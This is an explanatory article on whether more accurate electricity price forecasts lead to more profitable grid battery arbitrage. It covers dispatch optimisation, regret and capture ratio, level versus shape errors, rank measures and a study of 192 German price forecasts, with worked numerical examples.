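# Forecast error and decision value: do better electricity price forecasts lead to better battery dispatch?

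## How a battery uses price forecasts, and two ways to judge them

A grid battery is a large rechargeable battery connected to the electricity network. Wholesale electricity prices vary through the day because the network needs supply and demand to match at every moment, while demand and the output of wind and solar farms keep changing. A battery operator can earn money from these price changes by arbitrage, which means buying electricity at a low price to charge the battery and selling the stored energy later at a higher price. The operator usually has to commit to the purchase before knowing the later price, so the plan depends on a forecast.

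The United States had 43.6 gigawatts of utility-scale batteries at the end of 2025 and nearly 52 gigawatts by June 2026, according to *Battery storage capacity averaged 70% growth over the last three years* (2026) from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The EIA began asking operators for the main use of their batteries in its 2023 survey. Operators have reported that arbitrage was among the uses of 66% of battery capacity and the main use of 41%. The next most common main use, at 24%, was frequency regulation, the small corrections that hold the grid at 60 cycles per second. In California, large batteries mostly buy around midday, when solar power is plentiful, and sell in the evening, according to the *2024 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2025) from CAISO, the state's grid operator.

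Two ways to judge a price forecast used like this are to measure how close it comes to actual prices and to count the money the battery earns by following it. These can give conflicting results, and knowing what the battery can do helps explain how.

### The limits of the battery

Power, in megawatts (MW), is the rate at which a battery can charge or discharge. Energy capacity, in megawatt-hours (MWh), is how much it can hold. Duration is capacity divided by power, or the number of hours the battery takes to discharge fully at full power. Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, simulated two 3 MWh batteries on the German market, one with a power of 3 MW and so a duration of one hour, the other with a power of 1 MW and a duration of three hours. The one-hour battery can charge fully in the cheapest hour of the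 day and discharge fully in the most expensive. The three-hour battery has to spread each trade over three hours, which raises its average buying price and lowers its average selling price. With perfect price forecasts, the one-hour battery would have earned 109.05 euros a day per MWh traded in 2024, and the three-hour battery 86.33.

Charging and discharging also lose energy. The simulated batteries had a charging efficiency of 98% and a discharging efficiency of 97%, for a round-trip efficiency of about 95%. Then there is wear, since every cycle ages the cells. Maciejowska and colleagues set an operating cost of 11.63 euros per MWh and counted it twice, once for charging and once for discharging. For the one-hour battery, the daily profit per MWh of capacity is then

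profit = 0.97 × selling price − buying price ÷ 0.98 − 23.26

An operator who buys at 40 euros profits only if the selling price is above about 66 euros, and one who buys at 100 euros needs a selling price above about 129. The required spread (selling price minus buying price) grows from about 26 to 29 euros because lost energy costs more when prices are higher, while the wear cost stays the same.

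These figures depend heavily on the assumed hardware. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) assumes 90% efficiency in each direction and a battery cost of 50 euros per cycle, though it puts the realistic cost closer to 100. Its simulated operator trades only if the forecast spread, after losses, exceeds 50 euros. Under these assumptions, electricity bought at 40 euros must sell for about 105, rather than 66. Given the same forecast, the battery that needs only 66 would trade on many days when the other stays idle.

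A full schedule may contain several partial charges and discharges, and choosing it is an optimisation problem. Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, give a standard version. They divide the day into periods of Δ hours; in the Indian market they study, there are 96 periods of a quarter of an hour. In period t the battery draws power cₜ from the grid or delivers power dₜ to it, and xₜ is the energy it holds at the end of the period. With charging efficiency η₁ and discharging efficiency η₂,

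xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + Δ(η₁cₜ − dₜ/η₂)

Both cₜ and dₜ must stay within the power limits, xₜ must stay between zero and the energy capacity, and the battery may not charge and discharge in the same period. It must also end the day holding as much energy as it held at the start, so that it cannot show a profit simply by running itself down. If pₜ is the price, b the cost of fees and wear per MWh bought, and s the same cost per MWh sold, the profit is

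J = Δ Σₜ [(pₜ − s)dₜ − (pₜ + b)cₜ]

The model treats the battery as a price-taker, too small for its own trades to move the price. Without the ban on simultaneous charging and discharging, the model is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly and exactly. The ban matters only at very negative prices, when wasting electricity is profitable. With Mukherjee and Panda's cost assumptions for Germany, the optimal schedule without the ban may include charging and discharging at the same time once the price falls below about −77 euros per MWh.

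The operator does not know the prices pₜ in advance, so it uses forecasts instead. The program returns the schedule that would be best if the forecasts were right. The operator then follows that schedule, buying and selling at the actual prices.

### What the operator must forecast, and when

In a day-ahead auction, the operator commits to the whole of the next day at once. EPEX SPOT, an exchange that runs such auctions in thirteen European countries, closes its main order book at 12:00 on the day before delivery and publishes results from 12:57. Most markets use uniform pricing, so all successful buyers and sellers trade at the same clearing price in a given period. A day's forecast for European markets used to cover 24 hourly prices. It now covers 96, because these markets moved to quarter-hourly prices starting with delivery on 1 October 2025, as EPEX SPOT's *Successful Implementation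 of 15-Minute Market Time Unit (MTU) in SDAC* (2025) confirmed.

*Forecasting Electricity Prices* (Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron, 2022) puts the forecasting horizon at 12 to 14 hours for the first period of the next day and 36 to 38 hours for the last. On the morning of the auction, the forecaster knows the current day's day-ahead prices, because the previous day's auction settled them. Official forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output are generally available too. But the forecaster must predict the later hours of the next day without seeing how the first hours turn out. An operator can guard against buying power without a matching sale by using EPEX SPOT's loop blocks, which pair a buy order with a sell order so that the auction accepts or rejects them together.

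Continuous intraday trading lets the operator revise its day-ahead schedule. In Germany it opens at 15:00 on the day before delivery and runs until delivery starts. The exchange executes a trade whenever two orders match, so there is no single clearing price, and the price of the same quarter-hour can change from minute to minute. Traders place most of their orders in the last three or four hours, so forecasts for this market cover horizons from a few minutes to four hours. Forecasters can use newer predictions of wind and sun than they had for the day-ahead market. The window for cross-border trades is getting longer. In December 2025 ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators, approved moving the closing time for these trades from 60 minutes before delivery to 30.

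A real-time market sets prices as the power flows. Australia's National Electricity Market has settled trades every five minutes since 1 October 2021, according to the *5MS factsheet* from the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO). Under its *Pre-dispatch procedure* (2025), AEMO publishes a price forecast in half-hour steps and recalculates it every half hour. At 12:30 each day, when participants can no longer change the price bands in their bids for the following day, AEMO extends the forecast to the end of the following day. A separate AEMO forecast, described in *Pre dispatch*, covers the next hour in five-minute steps and is updated every five minutes. A battery operator in such a market can plan the whole day, carry out only the next few minutes of the plan, and then plan again.

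AEMO computes its half-hourly forecast partly from participants' bids and publishes it partly to help them decide what to do. They may then change the quantities they offer, and AEMO warns that this rebidding can greatly affect the forecast's accuracy. A predicted evening price peak may attract enough extra supply to flatten it, so part of the error in such a forecast comes from participants acting on it.

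### Measuring error and measuring money

The error in a period is the actual price minus the forecast price. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large errors more weight than the MAE does. Both are in the same units as the price.

The forecast that minimizes expected MAE can differ from the one that minimizes expected RMSE. Suppose the price in a given hour has an 80% chance of being 50 and a 20% chance of being 300. The median, 50, minimizes expected MAE, while the mean, 100, minimizes expected RMSE. A forecaster who minimizes expected MAE will therefore forecast 50, which doesn't reflect the possible spike that a battery operator would like to know about.

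A battery earns more in a volatile year whatever forecast it uses, so judging a forecast by profit requires a benchmark. The usual benchmark is the perfect-foresight profit, which is what the same battery would have earned if all prices had been known in advance. Regret is the perfect-foresight profit minus the profit earned with the forecast. The capture ratio is the profit earned with the forecast divided by the perfect-foresight profit.

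Regret is an amount of money and the capture ratio is a share, so one can improve while the other worsens. In the German simulation by Maciejowska and colleagues, the one-hour battery could have earned 6.23 euros a day per MWh in 2020 with perfect foresight, and earned 3.38 on average across the forecasts tested. In 2022, when prices peaked, it could have earned 143.18 and earned 129.45. The capture ratio rose from 54% to 90%, but regret grew from 2.85 to 13.73 euros. The ratio can also take extreme values when there is little to earn. The three-hour battery could have made only 1.70 euros a day in 2020, and with the worst forecast it lost 1.73, a capture ratio of about −100%. It could lose money because the simulated battery ran a full cycle every day, whether or not the trade looked profitable.

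*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three ways a weather forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster believes, quality is the match between forecasts and outcomes, and value is the benefit people gain by using forecasts in their decisions. MAE and RMSE measure quality, while regret and the capture ratio measure value. Consistency matters when a forecaster has a reason to report something other than an honest expectation. The forecaster in the example above has such a reason if the honest expectation is 100 and the pay depends on MAE.

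The value of a forecast in this sense depends on who uses it. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it by influencing decisions. A price forecast may be worth a good deal to the operator of a one-hour battery, but nothing to the operator of a battery whose wear costs are so high that it would have stayed idle anyway. Murphy also noted that value need not rise steadily with quality if one looks at only one aspect of quality. A single score such as MAE measures only one aspect.

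### Two forecasts for four hours

A small example shows how much the two kinds of merit can differ. A battery holds 1 MWh, charges or discharges fully in one hour, loses no energy and has no trading or wear costs. It may complete one cycle, buying in one hour and selling in a later one. Prices are in euros per MWh.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual price | 40 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
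| Forecast A | 90 | 80 | 110 | 140 |
| Forecast B | 38 | 42 | 76 | 74 |

Forecast A is 50 too high in every hour, so its MAE and RMSE are both 50, which is very poor by ordinary standards. But it correctly places the lowest price in the second hour and the highest in the last. The operator buys at 30, sells at 90 and earns 60 euros. No schedule could have earned more, so regret is zero and the capture ratio is 100%. The constant error does no harm here because it raises the expected purchase cost and the expected sale income by the same amount.

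Forecast B has absolute errors of 2, 12, 16 and 16, which give an MAE of 11.5, less than a quarter of A's, and an RMSE of about 12.8. But an operator who follows B buys in hour 1, at 40, and sells in hour 3, at 60. The profit is 20 euros, the regret is 40 euros and the capture ratio is 33%. Buying in the wrong hour accounts for 10 euros of the regret, and selling in the wrong hour accounts for the other 30.

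The larger of those losses occurred because Forecast B put hour 3 slightly above hour 4, at 76 against 74. If it had put hour 4 at 77, its MAE would have fallen only from 11.5 to 10.75, but the operator would have sold at 90 and earned 50 euros instead of 20. Most small changes to a forecast leave the schedule, and therefore the profit, unchanged, but a few switch the schedule to a different hour and change the profit abruptly.

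Accuracy still matters, since a forecast with no error has no regret. Profit is also linear in prices, so the expected profit of a fixed schedule depends only on the expected price in each period. Mukherjee and Panda use this to split expected regret into two parts. One part remains even if the forecast equals the true expected price given everything known at the time, and no forecaster with the same information can recover it. The other part comes from the forecasting method and vanishes if the forecast equals that expected price. This ideal forecast also has the lowest expected squared error, so the most accurate forecast by that measure is also the most profitable, at least for an operator who commits to a schedule in advance and cares only about average profit. Real forecasts all fall short of this ideal, and MAE and RMSE measure how far they fall short but not whether the shortfall changes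 the schedule.

Forecasts A and B are invented, and a real model is unlikely to miss by exactly 50 euros in every hour. Real models tend to learn from much the same data, so the more accurate of two may well be the more profitable nearly every time, though recent work gives some reason to doubt this. Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, tested general-purpose forecasting models against specialised ones in Germany, Poland and Spain, and found that greater statistical accuracy did not translate directly into greater profit. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (2026) describes the step from better forecasts to economic value as still unclear. How often does the more accurate forecast earn less in real markets, and how much money is at stake when it does?

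## Which forecast errors change the schedule

A forecast error costs a battery operator nothing unless it leads to a different schedule. Whether it does depends on how prices enter the dispatch problem. Let qₜ = dₜ − cₜ be the power the battery delivers to the grid in period t, which is negative while it charges. The profit in the model of Mukherjee and Panda can then be written as

J = Δ Σₜ pₜqₜ − Δ Σₜ (b cₜ + s dₜ)

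where b and s are again the trading costs per MWh bought and sold. Prices appear only in the first sum. None of the battery's constraints contains a price, so a forecast cannot make a schedule possible or impossible. It can only alter how the possible schedules compare with one another.

### Why the level of a forecast hardly matters

Add up the storage equation, xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + Δ(η₁cₜ − dₜ/η₂), over the whole day. Since the battery must end the day at its starting charge, the changes in stored energy sum to zero, which leaves

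Δ Σₜ dₜ = η Δ Σₜ cₜ, where η = η₁η₂ is the round-trip efficiency.

Write T for the energy charged during the day, Δ Σₜ cₜ. The battery takes T from the grid and returns ηT, so its net sales are −(1 − η)T under every permitted schedule. Now add the same amount k to every price. The profit of a schedule changes by k times its net sales:

J(p + k) = J(p) − k(1 − η)T

A level error, meaning an error that is the same in every period, therefore acts like an extra charge of k(1 − η) on each MWh bought. With a round-trip efficiency of 85%, a forecast that is 50 euros too high acts like a charge of 7.50 euros. At the 95% efficiency of the German batteries described earlier, the charge falls to about 2.50 euros, and with no losses it disappears.

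An extra 7.50 euros matters only for trades that are close to breaking even. Suppose η is 85%, trading costs are 5 euros per MWh bought, and the selling price is 100 euros, so each MWh bought brings in 85. Buying at 74 leaves 6 euros after costs. A forecast that is 50 too high puts the two prices at 124 and 150, so the trade appears to lose 1.50 and the operator passes up the 6 euros. Buying at 84 would lose 4 euros, but a forecast that is 50 too low puts the prices at 34 and 50, so the trade appears to gain 3.50 and the operator makes it. The operator therefore trades too little when forecasts are too high and too much when they are too low. Mukherjee and Panda prove more generally that, for a battery with losses, raising the whole forecast can never increase the energy that the optimal schedule charges.

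The identity does not hold without the rule about the final charge, because net sales then no longer depend only on losses. An operator who starts the day with 1 MWh stored and may finish with none has to compare today's price with the value of keeping that energy for tomorrow. If the operator has set that value separately, a level error of 50 euros shifts the comparison by almost the full 50 euros.

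The identity also requires that the battery do nothing but arbitrage. In *Economic Impact of Forecast Errors on BESS Participation*, Ebrahimi, Mohiti Ardakani and colleagues simulated a small Swedish battery energy storage system (BESS) that sold frequency reserves as well as energy at 2025 prices. A forecast bias of 20% left its profit about 14.7% below the perfect-foresight profit, while a forecast variance of 20% cost only 1.0%. The loss from bias is consistent with the identity, because a percentage bias, if it applies evenly, scales the price spreads as well as moving the level, and an operator who misjudges energy prices relative to reserve prices will divide the battery badly between the two markets. The small loss from variance is less surprising given that the simulated operator planned against many price scenarios at once. Scattering those scenarios more widely around the right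 average leaves the expected prices, and so most of the schedule, unchanged.

### A bound on the cost of an error

Mukherjee and Panda use the same identity to limit how much regret an error can cause. Let f be the forecast, ẑ the schedule that is best at the forecast prices, and z* the perfect-foresight schedule. At the forecast prices, ẑ earns at least as much as z*. If it earns less at the actual prices, the difference can only come from errors in periods where the two schedules do different things. Trading costs cancel in the algebra, and what remains is

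regret ≤ Δ Σₜ (pₜ − fₜ)(q*ₜ − q̂ₜ)

where q*ₜ and q̂ₜ are the net power deliveries under z* and ẑ. Next, split the error in each period into its daily average k, which is the level error, and the remainder eₜ, which is the shape error. Applying the energy balance to the level error gives

regret ≤ |k|(1 − η)|T* − T̂| + Δ Σₜ |eₜ||q*ₜ − q̂ₜ|

The level error is multiplied by the share of energy lost in the battery and by the difference between the amounts of energy the two schedules charge. Both factors are small, and the second is zero if the schedules trade the same volume at different times. Neither factor applies to the shape error, which counts in full wherever the schedules differ.

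For Forecast B in the earlier four-hour example, the level error is 2.5 euros and the shape errors are 4.5, 9.5, 13.5 and 18.5 in absolute value. Both schedules charge 1 MWh, so the level error adds nothing to the bound on regret. The schedules differ by 1 MWh in every hour, so the bound is the sum of the shape errors, 46 euros. The actual regret was 40 euros. Forecast A had no shape error, and its regret was zero.

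The bound is close in that example, but it can be very loose because absolute values treat helpful and harmful errors alike. For instance, overstating the price in the most expensive hour only strengthens the case for selling then. The bound also requires both schedules, so anyone who can compute it can compute the regret directly. It is useful mainly for showing why MAE and RMSE are misleading, since both count a level error in full.

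### Thresholds

The optimality conditions of the dispatch problem show more exactly which errors are harmless. Solving the linear program also produces a value μₜ for each period, the worth of one more MWh in storage at that time. From it, Mukherjee and Panda derive two thresholds:

charge at full power if the price is below η₁μₜ − b
discharge at full power if the price is above μₜ/η₂ + s

The battery stays idle when the price is between the thresholds and runs at part power only when the price equals one of them. The value μₜ stays constant until the battery is full or empty.

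Suppose stored energy is worth 100 euros, round-trip efficiency is 85%, split evenly between charging and discharging, and charging and discharging each cost 5 euros. The operator then charges below about 87 euros, discharges above about 113 and waits in between. If the forecast for one hour is 150 euros and the actual price is 900, the battery should discharge fully at either price, so the 750-euro error doesn't change the schedule. If the forecast is 110 and the actual price is 120, an error of only 10 euros leaves the battery idle when it should have discharged. That mistake loses little money because 120 is barely above the threshold. Errors are expensive when the forecast is on the wrong side of a threshold and the actual price is far beyond it.

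More generally, if every actual price falls on the same side of the thresholds as its forecast, the schedule made from the forecast is also optimal at the actual prices, and regret is zero. Periods in which the battery runs at part power are more sensitive to forecast errors, because their price sets the threshold for the others. In Mukherjee and Panda's Indian data, a 1 MW, 4 MWh battery typically discharges in only 16 to 23 of the day's 96 quarter-hours. Choosing the right quarter-hours matters much more than forecasting the exact price in each.

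### Regret that no forecast can remove

Mukherjee and Panda's split of expected regret, mentioned earlier, can now be written out. Let m be the expected price in each period given what the forecaster knows before bidding, and let Π*(·) be the highest profit attainable at a given set of prices. Then

expected regret = E[Π*(p) − Π*(m)] + E[Π*(m) − J(m, ẑ)]

The term E[Π*(p) − Π*(m)] is irreducible regret, and E[Π*(m) − J(m, ẑ)] is reducible regret, which a better method can remove.

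Suppose a lossless, costless 1 MWh battery can complete one cycle, buying at 40 euros in the morning. The price will be 80 euros at 18:00. The evening peak is equally likely to come at 19:00 or 20:00, with a price of 120 euros in the peak hour and 60 in the other. With perfect foresight, the operator always sells at 120 and earns 80 euros. The best possible advance forecast is 90 euros for both 19:00 and 20:00. An operator who follows it sells in one of those hours and earns 50 euros on average, so 30 euros of regret are irreducible. If a poor model forecasts 95 euros for 18:00, the operator sells then at 80 and earns 40. Expected regret rises to 40 euros, of which 10 are reducible.

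Irreducible regret is never negative on average, because an operator who knows the actual prices can pick the best schedule for each day, while one who knows only average prices must choose one schedule for all the days that look alike in advance. Newer information, such as a later wind forecast, can reduce this regret.

Nobody observes m in real data, so there is no direct way to tell how much of a battery's regret is reducible. An operator who treats the whole gap to perfect foresight as the possible gain from a better model will overestimate that gain, perhaps by a lot. Comparing methods is safer, because two forecasts based on the same information have the same irreducible regret, and any difference in their expected regret comes from the methods.

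### Stretched and squeezed spreads

A forecast can also get the times of high and low prices right while exaggerating or understating the differences between them. Suppose the forecast equals α times the actual price plus a constant k. Mukherjee and Panda prove that the operator will choose the schedule that would be best at the actual prices if the buying cost were (b + k(1 − η))/α and the selling cost were s/α. Because sales are a fixed share of purchases, the two costs combine into one cost per MWh bought, b + ηs, which the forecast in effect replaces with

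(b + ηs + k(1 − η)) / α

With k = 0 and a true cost of 10 euros per MWh, a forecast that halves every price leads the operator to trade as if the cost were 20 euros and skip trades that would have earned up to 10 euros per MWh. A forecast that doubles every price leads the operator to trade as if the cost were 5 euros and make trades that lose up to 5 euros per MWh.

Two such errors can cancel. At 85% efficiency, a forecast equal to 1.2 times the actual price plus 13.33 euros is wrong in almost every period, but the apparent cost is still 10 euros and the schedule is correct. If trading is free, multiplying the forecast by any positive number has no effect on the schedule, even for a battery with losses, because it is equivalent to changing the currency unit.

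Forecast spreads do harm when they are wider or narrower than the expected prices justify, but they don't need to be as wide as actual spreads. In the evening-peak example, the ideal forecast has 90 and 90 where the actual prices are 120 and 60. It is flatter because the forecaster does not know when the peak will come, and widening the spread would only lead to trades that lose money on average.

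The same algebra applies when users deliberately correct a forecast. Matsumoto Lab's *Battery Storage Operation Simulator (Beta)* lets users apply "guard bands", which lower the forecast selling price and raise the forecast buying price according to the size of past forecast errors. In the dispatch problem, this amounts to raising s and b, so Mukherjee and Panda treat guard bands and level shifts as the same kind of correction.

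### Is the order of prices enough?

If level hardly matters and scale matters only through costs, an operator might seem to need only the order of the periods from cheapest to most expensive. Falezza (2026) argues this for continuous intraday trading in *When Forecast Accuracy Fails*. He claims that any transformation that preserves the order of prices leaves the charging and discharging decisions unchanged, so he judges forecasts by a threshold for Kendall's tau, a measure of how well they order prices.

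Whether the argument holds depends on the battery. In the linear dispatch model, every improvement to a schedule can be built from changes that involve only two periods. Moving a purchase to another period pays if that period is cheaper, and moving a sale pays if the other period is dearer. The order of prices settles both. But the operator can also add a purchase and a matching sale, and this pays only if

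η × selling price − buying price > b + ηs

Without losses or trading costs, a cycle is profitable whenever the selling price is above the buying price, so the operator only needs to know the order of prices. This is true for a battery of any duration, as long as its number of cycles isn't limited. With losses or costs, the operator can still use the order to find the best times to buy and sell, but also needs to know the size of the spread to decide how many cycles are worth making.

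Suppose a lossless battery can charge or discharge fully in one hour, starts empty, and costs 5 euros in wear per cycle. Prices are in euros per MWh.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual price | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Forecast | 10 | 21 | 20 | 22 |

The forecast ranks all four hours correctly by price, so its rank correlation with the actual prices is 1. At the forecast prices, the best plan is a single cycle from hour 1 to hour 4, with an expected profit of 7 euros. Two cycles would bring only 3 euros, because selling at 21 and buying back at 20 does not cover the wear from the extra cycle. At the actual prices, the single cycle earns 25 euros and two cycles would have earned 30, so the operator forgoes 5 euros despite the correct ranking.

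Energy losses cause the same problem. Falezza's simulated battery has an efficiency of 95% in each direction, or 90.25% round trip. Buying at 90 euros and selling at 98 returns 88.4 euros per MWh bought, so the trade loses 1.6 euros before wear. A forecast that is 80 euros too low in both hours gives prices of 10 and 18. The order and spread are unchanged, but the trade now appears to return 16.2 euros for an outlay of 10. An operator who follows this forecast will trade and lose money. Falezza's battery also has a wear cost of 4 euros per MWh, so his claim is an approximation even for his own simulation.

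When cycles are limited, a forecast that ranks the hours correctly can also lead to the wrong schedule, even if trading is free and lossless. If the cheapest hour comes before the most expensive, a one-hour battery allowed one cycle should buy in the cheapest and sell in the most expensive, so the ranking is enough. If the most expensive hour comes first and the battery starts empty, the operator has to choose between selling in that hour and buying in the cheapest. With actual prices of 10, 30, 5 and 20, the best trade buys in hour 1 and sells in hour 2, for a profit of 20 euros. A forecast of 10, 26, 1 and 25 preserves the order but predicts a profit of 16 euros for that trade and 24 for buying in hour 3 and selling in hour 4, which actually earns 15.

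A forecast doesn't have to put every hour in the right order either. In the four-hour day used with forecasts A and B, actual prices are 40, 30, 60 and 90. A forecast of 50, 30, 45 and 90 reverses hours 1 and 3, which lowers Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) from 1 to 0.67. The operator still buys in hour 2 and sells in hour 4, so regret is zero.

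The cost of forecasting two prices in the wrong order depends on the difference between them. The 2022 review by Maciejowska and colleagues describes an example from their own earlier studies, in which the owner of a small wind farm sells each hour's output in either the day-ahead or the intraday market, whichever has the higher forecast price. The percentage of hours in which the forecast picked the right market did not necessarily match the extra income. Choosing the wrong market costs 1 euro per MWh when the prices are 1 euro apart and 100 euros when they are 100 euros apart, but the percentage counts both mistakes equally.

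Rank correlation is still a reasonable measure in practice. A real model that orders the hours well usually has roughly the right spreads too, and few models would compress a day's price spreads as severely as the forecast of 10, 21, 20 and 22. But two forecasts with the same rank correlation can lead to different earnings, especially if the battery has high wear costs.

### Power plants and large consumers

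The earliest studies of what price errors cost looked mainly at power plants and industrial consumers, which can lose a lot of money from level errors. Unlike a battery, a power plant does not buy its energy in the market where it sells. If its fuel costs 60 euros per MWh of electricity, it should run when the price is above 60. If the actual price is 70 but the forecast is 50 too low, the plant stays off and forfeits 10 euros per MWh. The effect of a level error on expected profit again depends on net sales. An error of 50 euros changes the expected profit by 5,000 euros for a plant that generates 100 MWh, but by only 750 euros for a battery that charges 100 MWh at 85% efficiency, because the battery buys just 15 MWh more than it sells.

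Delarue, Van den Bosch and D'haeseleer (2010), in *Effect of the accuracy of price forecasting on profit*, simulated four types of power plant whose operators schedule them using price forecasts. They measured forecast error by the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the error as a percentage of the price. At a MAPE of 15%, a combined-cycle gas plant lost an average of 13.8% of its attainable profit, while a coal plant lost only 2.4%. The likely reason is that a plant whose fuel costs are far below most prices runs at nearly the same times whatever the forecast, while one whose fuel costs fall within the usual range of prices often switches on or off by mistake.

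The study also covered two kinds of hydropower. Cascade hydro, a chain of plants along one river, lost 2.0%. Pumped storage, which pumps water uphill when electricity is cheap and releases it through turbines when it is expensive, lost 12.1%. Pumped storage makes the same trade as a battery, and its loss shows that arbitrage can be sensitive to forecast error even though it is insensitive to level errors. All its profit comes from price spreads, so it is fully exposed to errors of shape.

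Delarue and colleagues found that MAPE alone could not predict the loss from biased forecasts, so they estimated it from both the MAPE and the average shift. According to the 2022 review, forecasts that were too low did much more damage than forecasts that were too high. It also reports that the gas plant's profit could easily be 20% below the optimum, while the coal plant's loss rarely exceeded 10%. Within a single hour, high and low forecasts have symmetric effects on profit, so the difference must arise elsewhere. Start-up decisions are a plausible cause, because a forecast that is too low may keep a plant off all day, including its most profitable hours, while a plant that starts by mistake still earns something at the peak.

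*Price forecast valuation for the NYISO electricity market* ranks forecasts for thermal plants in New York by the operating profit they produce over a long period. It, too, found that better scores on statistical measures did not guarantee more profit.

For consumers, Zareipour, in *Price Forecasting and Optimal Operation of Wholesale Customers*, introduced the Forecast Inaccuracy Economic Impact index (FIEI) in a thesis on the Ontario market. It is

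FIEI = (cost with the forecast − cost with perfect foresight) / cost with the forecast

A consumer who pays 103 dollars and could have paid 100 has an index of 2.9%. The numerator, the 3 dollars overpaid, is a buyer's version of regret. *Economic Impact of Electricity Market Price Forecasting Errors* (Zareipour, Canizares and Bhattacharya, 2010) compared these costs for two industrial consumers. The 2022 review identifies them as a factory with its own generators and a municipal water plant able to shift its electricity use. According to the review, lowering the MAPE by 1% cut costs by about 0.1% to 0.35%, but the 2010 paper concluded that MAPE was not a good measure of a forecast's economic effect. Zareipour's thesis had already found that the same forecasts could be accurate enough for one consumer but cause significant losses for another.

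One reason may be the energy balance. A factory with generators compares the market price with the cost of its own power, as a power plant does, so a level error can lead it to buy when it should generate. A consumer that must buy a fixed amount of electricity and can choose only when to buy it, such as a fleet of electric vehicles with a set amount of charging to do, is even less sensitive to level than a battery is. Mukherjee and Panda show that a common shift in the forecast has no effect on such a consumer's decision. If the actual prices in two periods are 5 and 10, a forecast of 12 and 17 still leads the fleet to charge in the cheaper period.

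Buyers who choose between a fixed price and a market price are in the same position as the power plant. The 2022 review describes a German strategy in which the buyer takes either the futures price, agreed in advance, or the day-ahead price, whichever is forecast to be lower. For a constant demand of 1 gigawatt throughout 2016, a model with an MAE 0.20 euros per MWh lower would have been worth about 90,000 euros. That is roughly one cent per MWh, or a twentieth of the reduction in MAE.

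Cai, Mae and Matsuhashi (2024) found that a forecast with a low mean squared error was not necessarily more profitable for consumers who adjust their demand to prices. They proposed a criterion that emphasises the timing of price peaks and dips. This kind of measure also suits a battery.

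## Measures of accuracy and usefulness, tested on 192 forecasts

Many battery operators buy their price forecasts from outside providers. They can choose between providers but can't change how the forecasts are made, so they need a measure that predicts which forecasts will earn them the most. To find one, Maciejowska and colleagues (*Energy Conversion and Management*, 2026) used 192 forecasts to operate the same two simulated batteries and compared six measures with the resulting profits.

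### Measures of order, timing and dispersion

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the day's hours, one by actual price and one by forecast price. If dₕ is the difference between the places of hour h in the two orderings, and the day has n hours, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σₕ dₕ² / (n(n² − 1))

A forecast that puts every hour in the right order scores 1, and one that reverses the order scores −1. Maciejowska and colleagues average the daily values and call the result Corr-f. An earlier paper, *Analysing the economic benefit of electricity price forecast in industrial load scheduling*, applied the same idea to a coal-conveying system with storage, using three forecasting methods and two years of prices from PJM, a large US market. Rank correlation was a better guide to the economic benefit than RMSE or MAPE.

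Two other measures look only at the cheapest and dearest hours. The min-max hour deviation (MHD) is the distance in hours between the actual cheapest hour and the hour the forecast shows as cheapest, plus the same distance for the dearest hour. The min-max price deviation (MPD) compares the actual prices in those hours instead:

MHD = |h_min − ĥ_min| + |h_max − ĥ_max|

MPD = |P(h_min) − P(ĥ_min)| + |P(h_max) − P(ĥ_max)|

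Hats mark the hours the forecast picks, and P is always the actual price. Both measures are averages over all days. Their values for forecasts A and B from the earlier four-hour example are as follows.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| MAE (euros) | 50 | 11.5 |
| RMSE (euros) | 50 | 12.8 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.6 |
| MHD (hours) | 0 | 2 |
| MPD (euros) | 0 | 40 |
| Regret (euros) | 0 | 40 |

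Forecast B places both the low and the high one hour too early, so its MHD is 2. Its MPD equals its regret.

MHD and MPD can disagree. Maciejowska and colleagues show two forecasts for the same prices, each with an RMSE of 10 and an MAE of 9. One earns 24.68 euros and the other 0.16. The profitable forecast has the worse MHD, 6.5 against 1.5, because it picks hours far from the right ones. But prices in those hours are almost as good, and its MPD is only 0.91, against 13.50. (These figures seem to be averages over the two trades rather than the sums in the formulas. Doubling the MPDs gives a gap of about 25 euros, close to the gap in profit.)

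The study's measure of dispersion, Cov-e, needs many days of data. For each pair of hours, multiply the two forecast errors and average the product over all days. The averages fill a 24-by-24 matrix Σ̂, and

Cov-e = log det Σ̂

The determinant is small if the errors are small or if the errors in different hours rise and fall together. Suppose two hours each have an RMSE of 10 euros. If their errors are unrelated, the determinant is 10,000 and Cov-e is 9.21. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the determinant is 1,900 and Cov-e is 7.55. The RMSE is the same in both cases, but the typical error in the spread between the two hours falls from 14.1 to 4.5 euros.

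However, Cov-e does not measure spread errors alone. A correlation of −0.9 gives the same determinant as a correlation of 0.9, 1,900, although the typical spread error is 19.5 euros. This may not matter much in practice, because price errors in neighbouring hours probably move in the same direction far more often than in opposite directions.

### How the 192 forecasts differ

All the forecasts are for hourly day-ahead prices in the German market from 2020 to 2024. They use different methods but much the same information: past prices, official forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output, and the prices of coal, gas, oil and emission allowances.

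A third of the 192 forecasts come from ARX models, which are linear regressions with 16 coefficients. Their past prices are mainly those for the same hour one, two and seven days earlier. NARX models feed the same inputs into a neural network with one hidden layer of five neurons, and average ten trained networks. LEAR models start from many more inputs, including all 24 prices from each of those three earlier days, and use LASSO, a statistical method, to discard the inputs that add little.

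Each model type comes in eight versions, which result from three choices:

- The model can forecast each price directly, or forecast the day's average price and each hour's deviation from it separately.
- It can learn from the raw data, or from data transformed to dampen price spikes.
- It can have separate coefficients for each hour, or one pooled set for the whole day.

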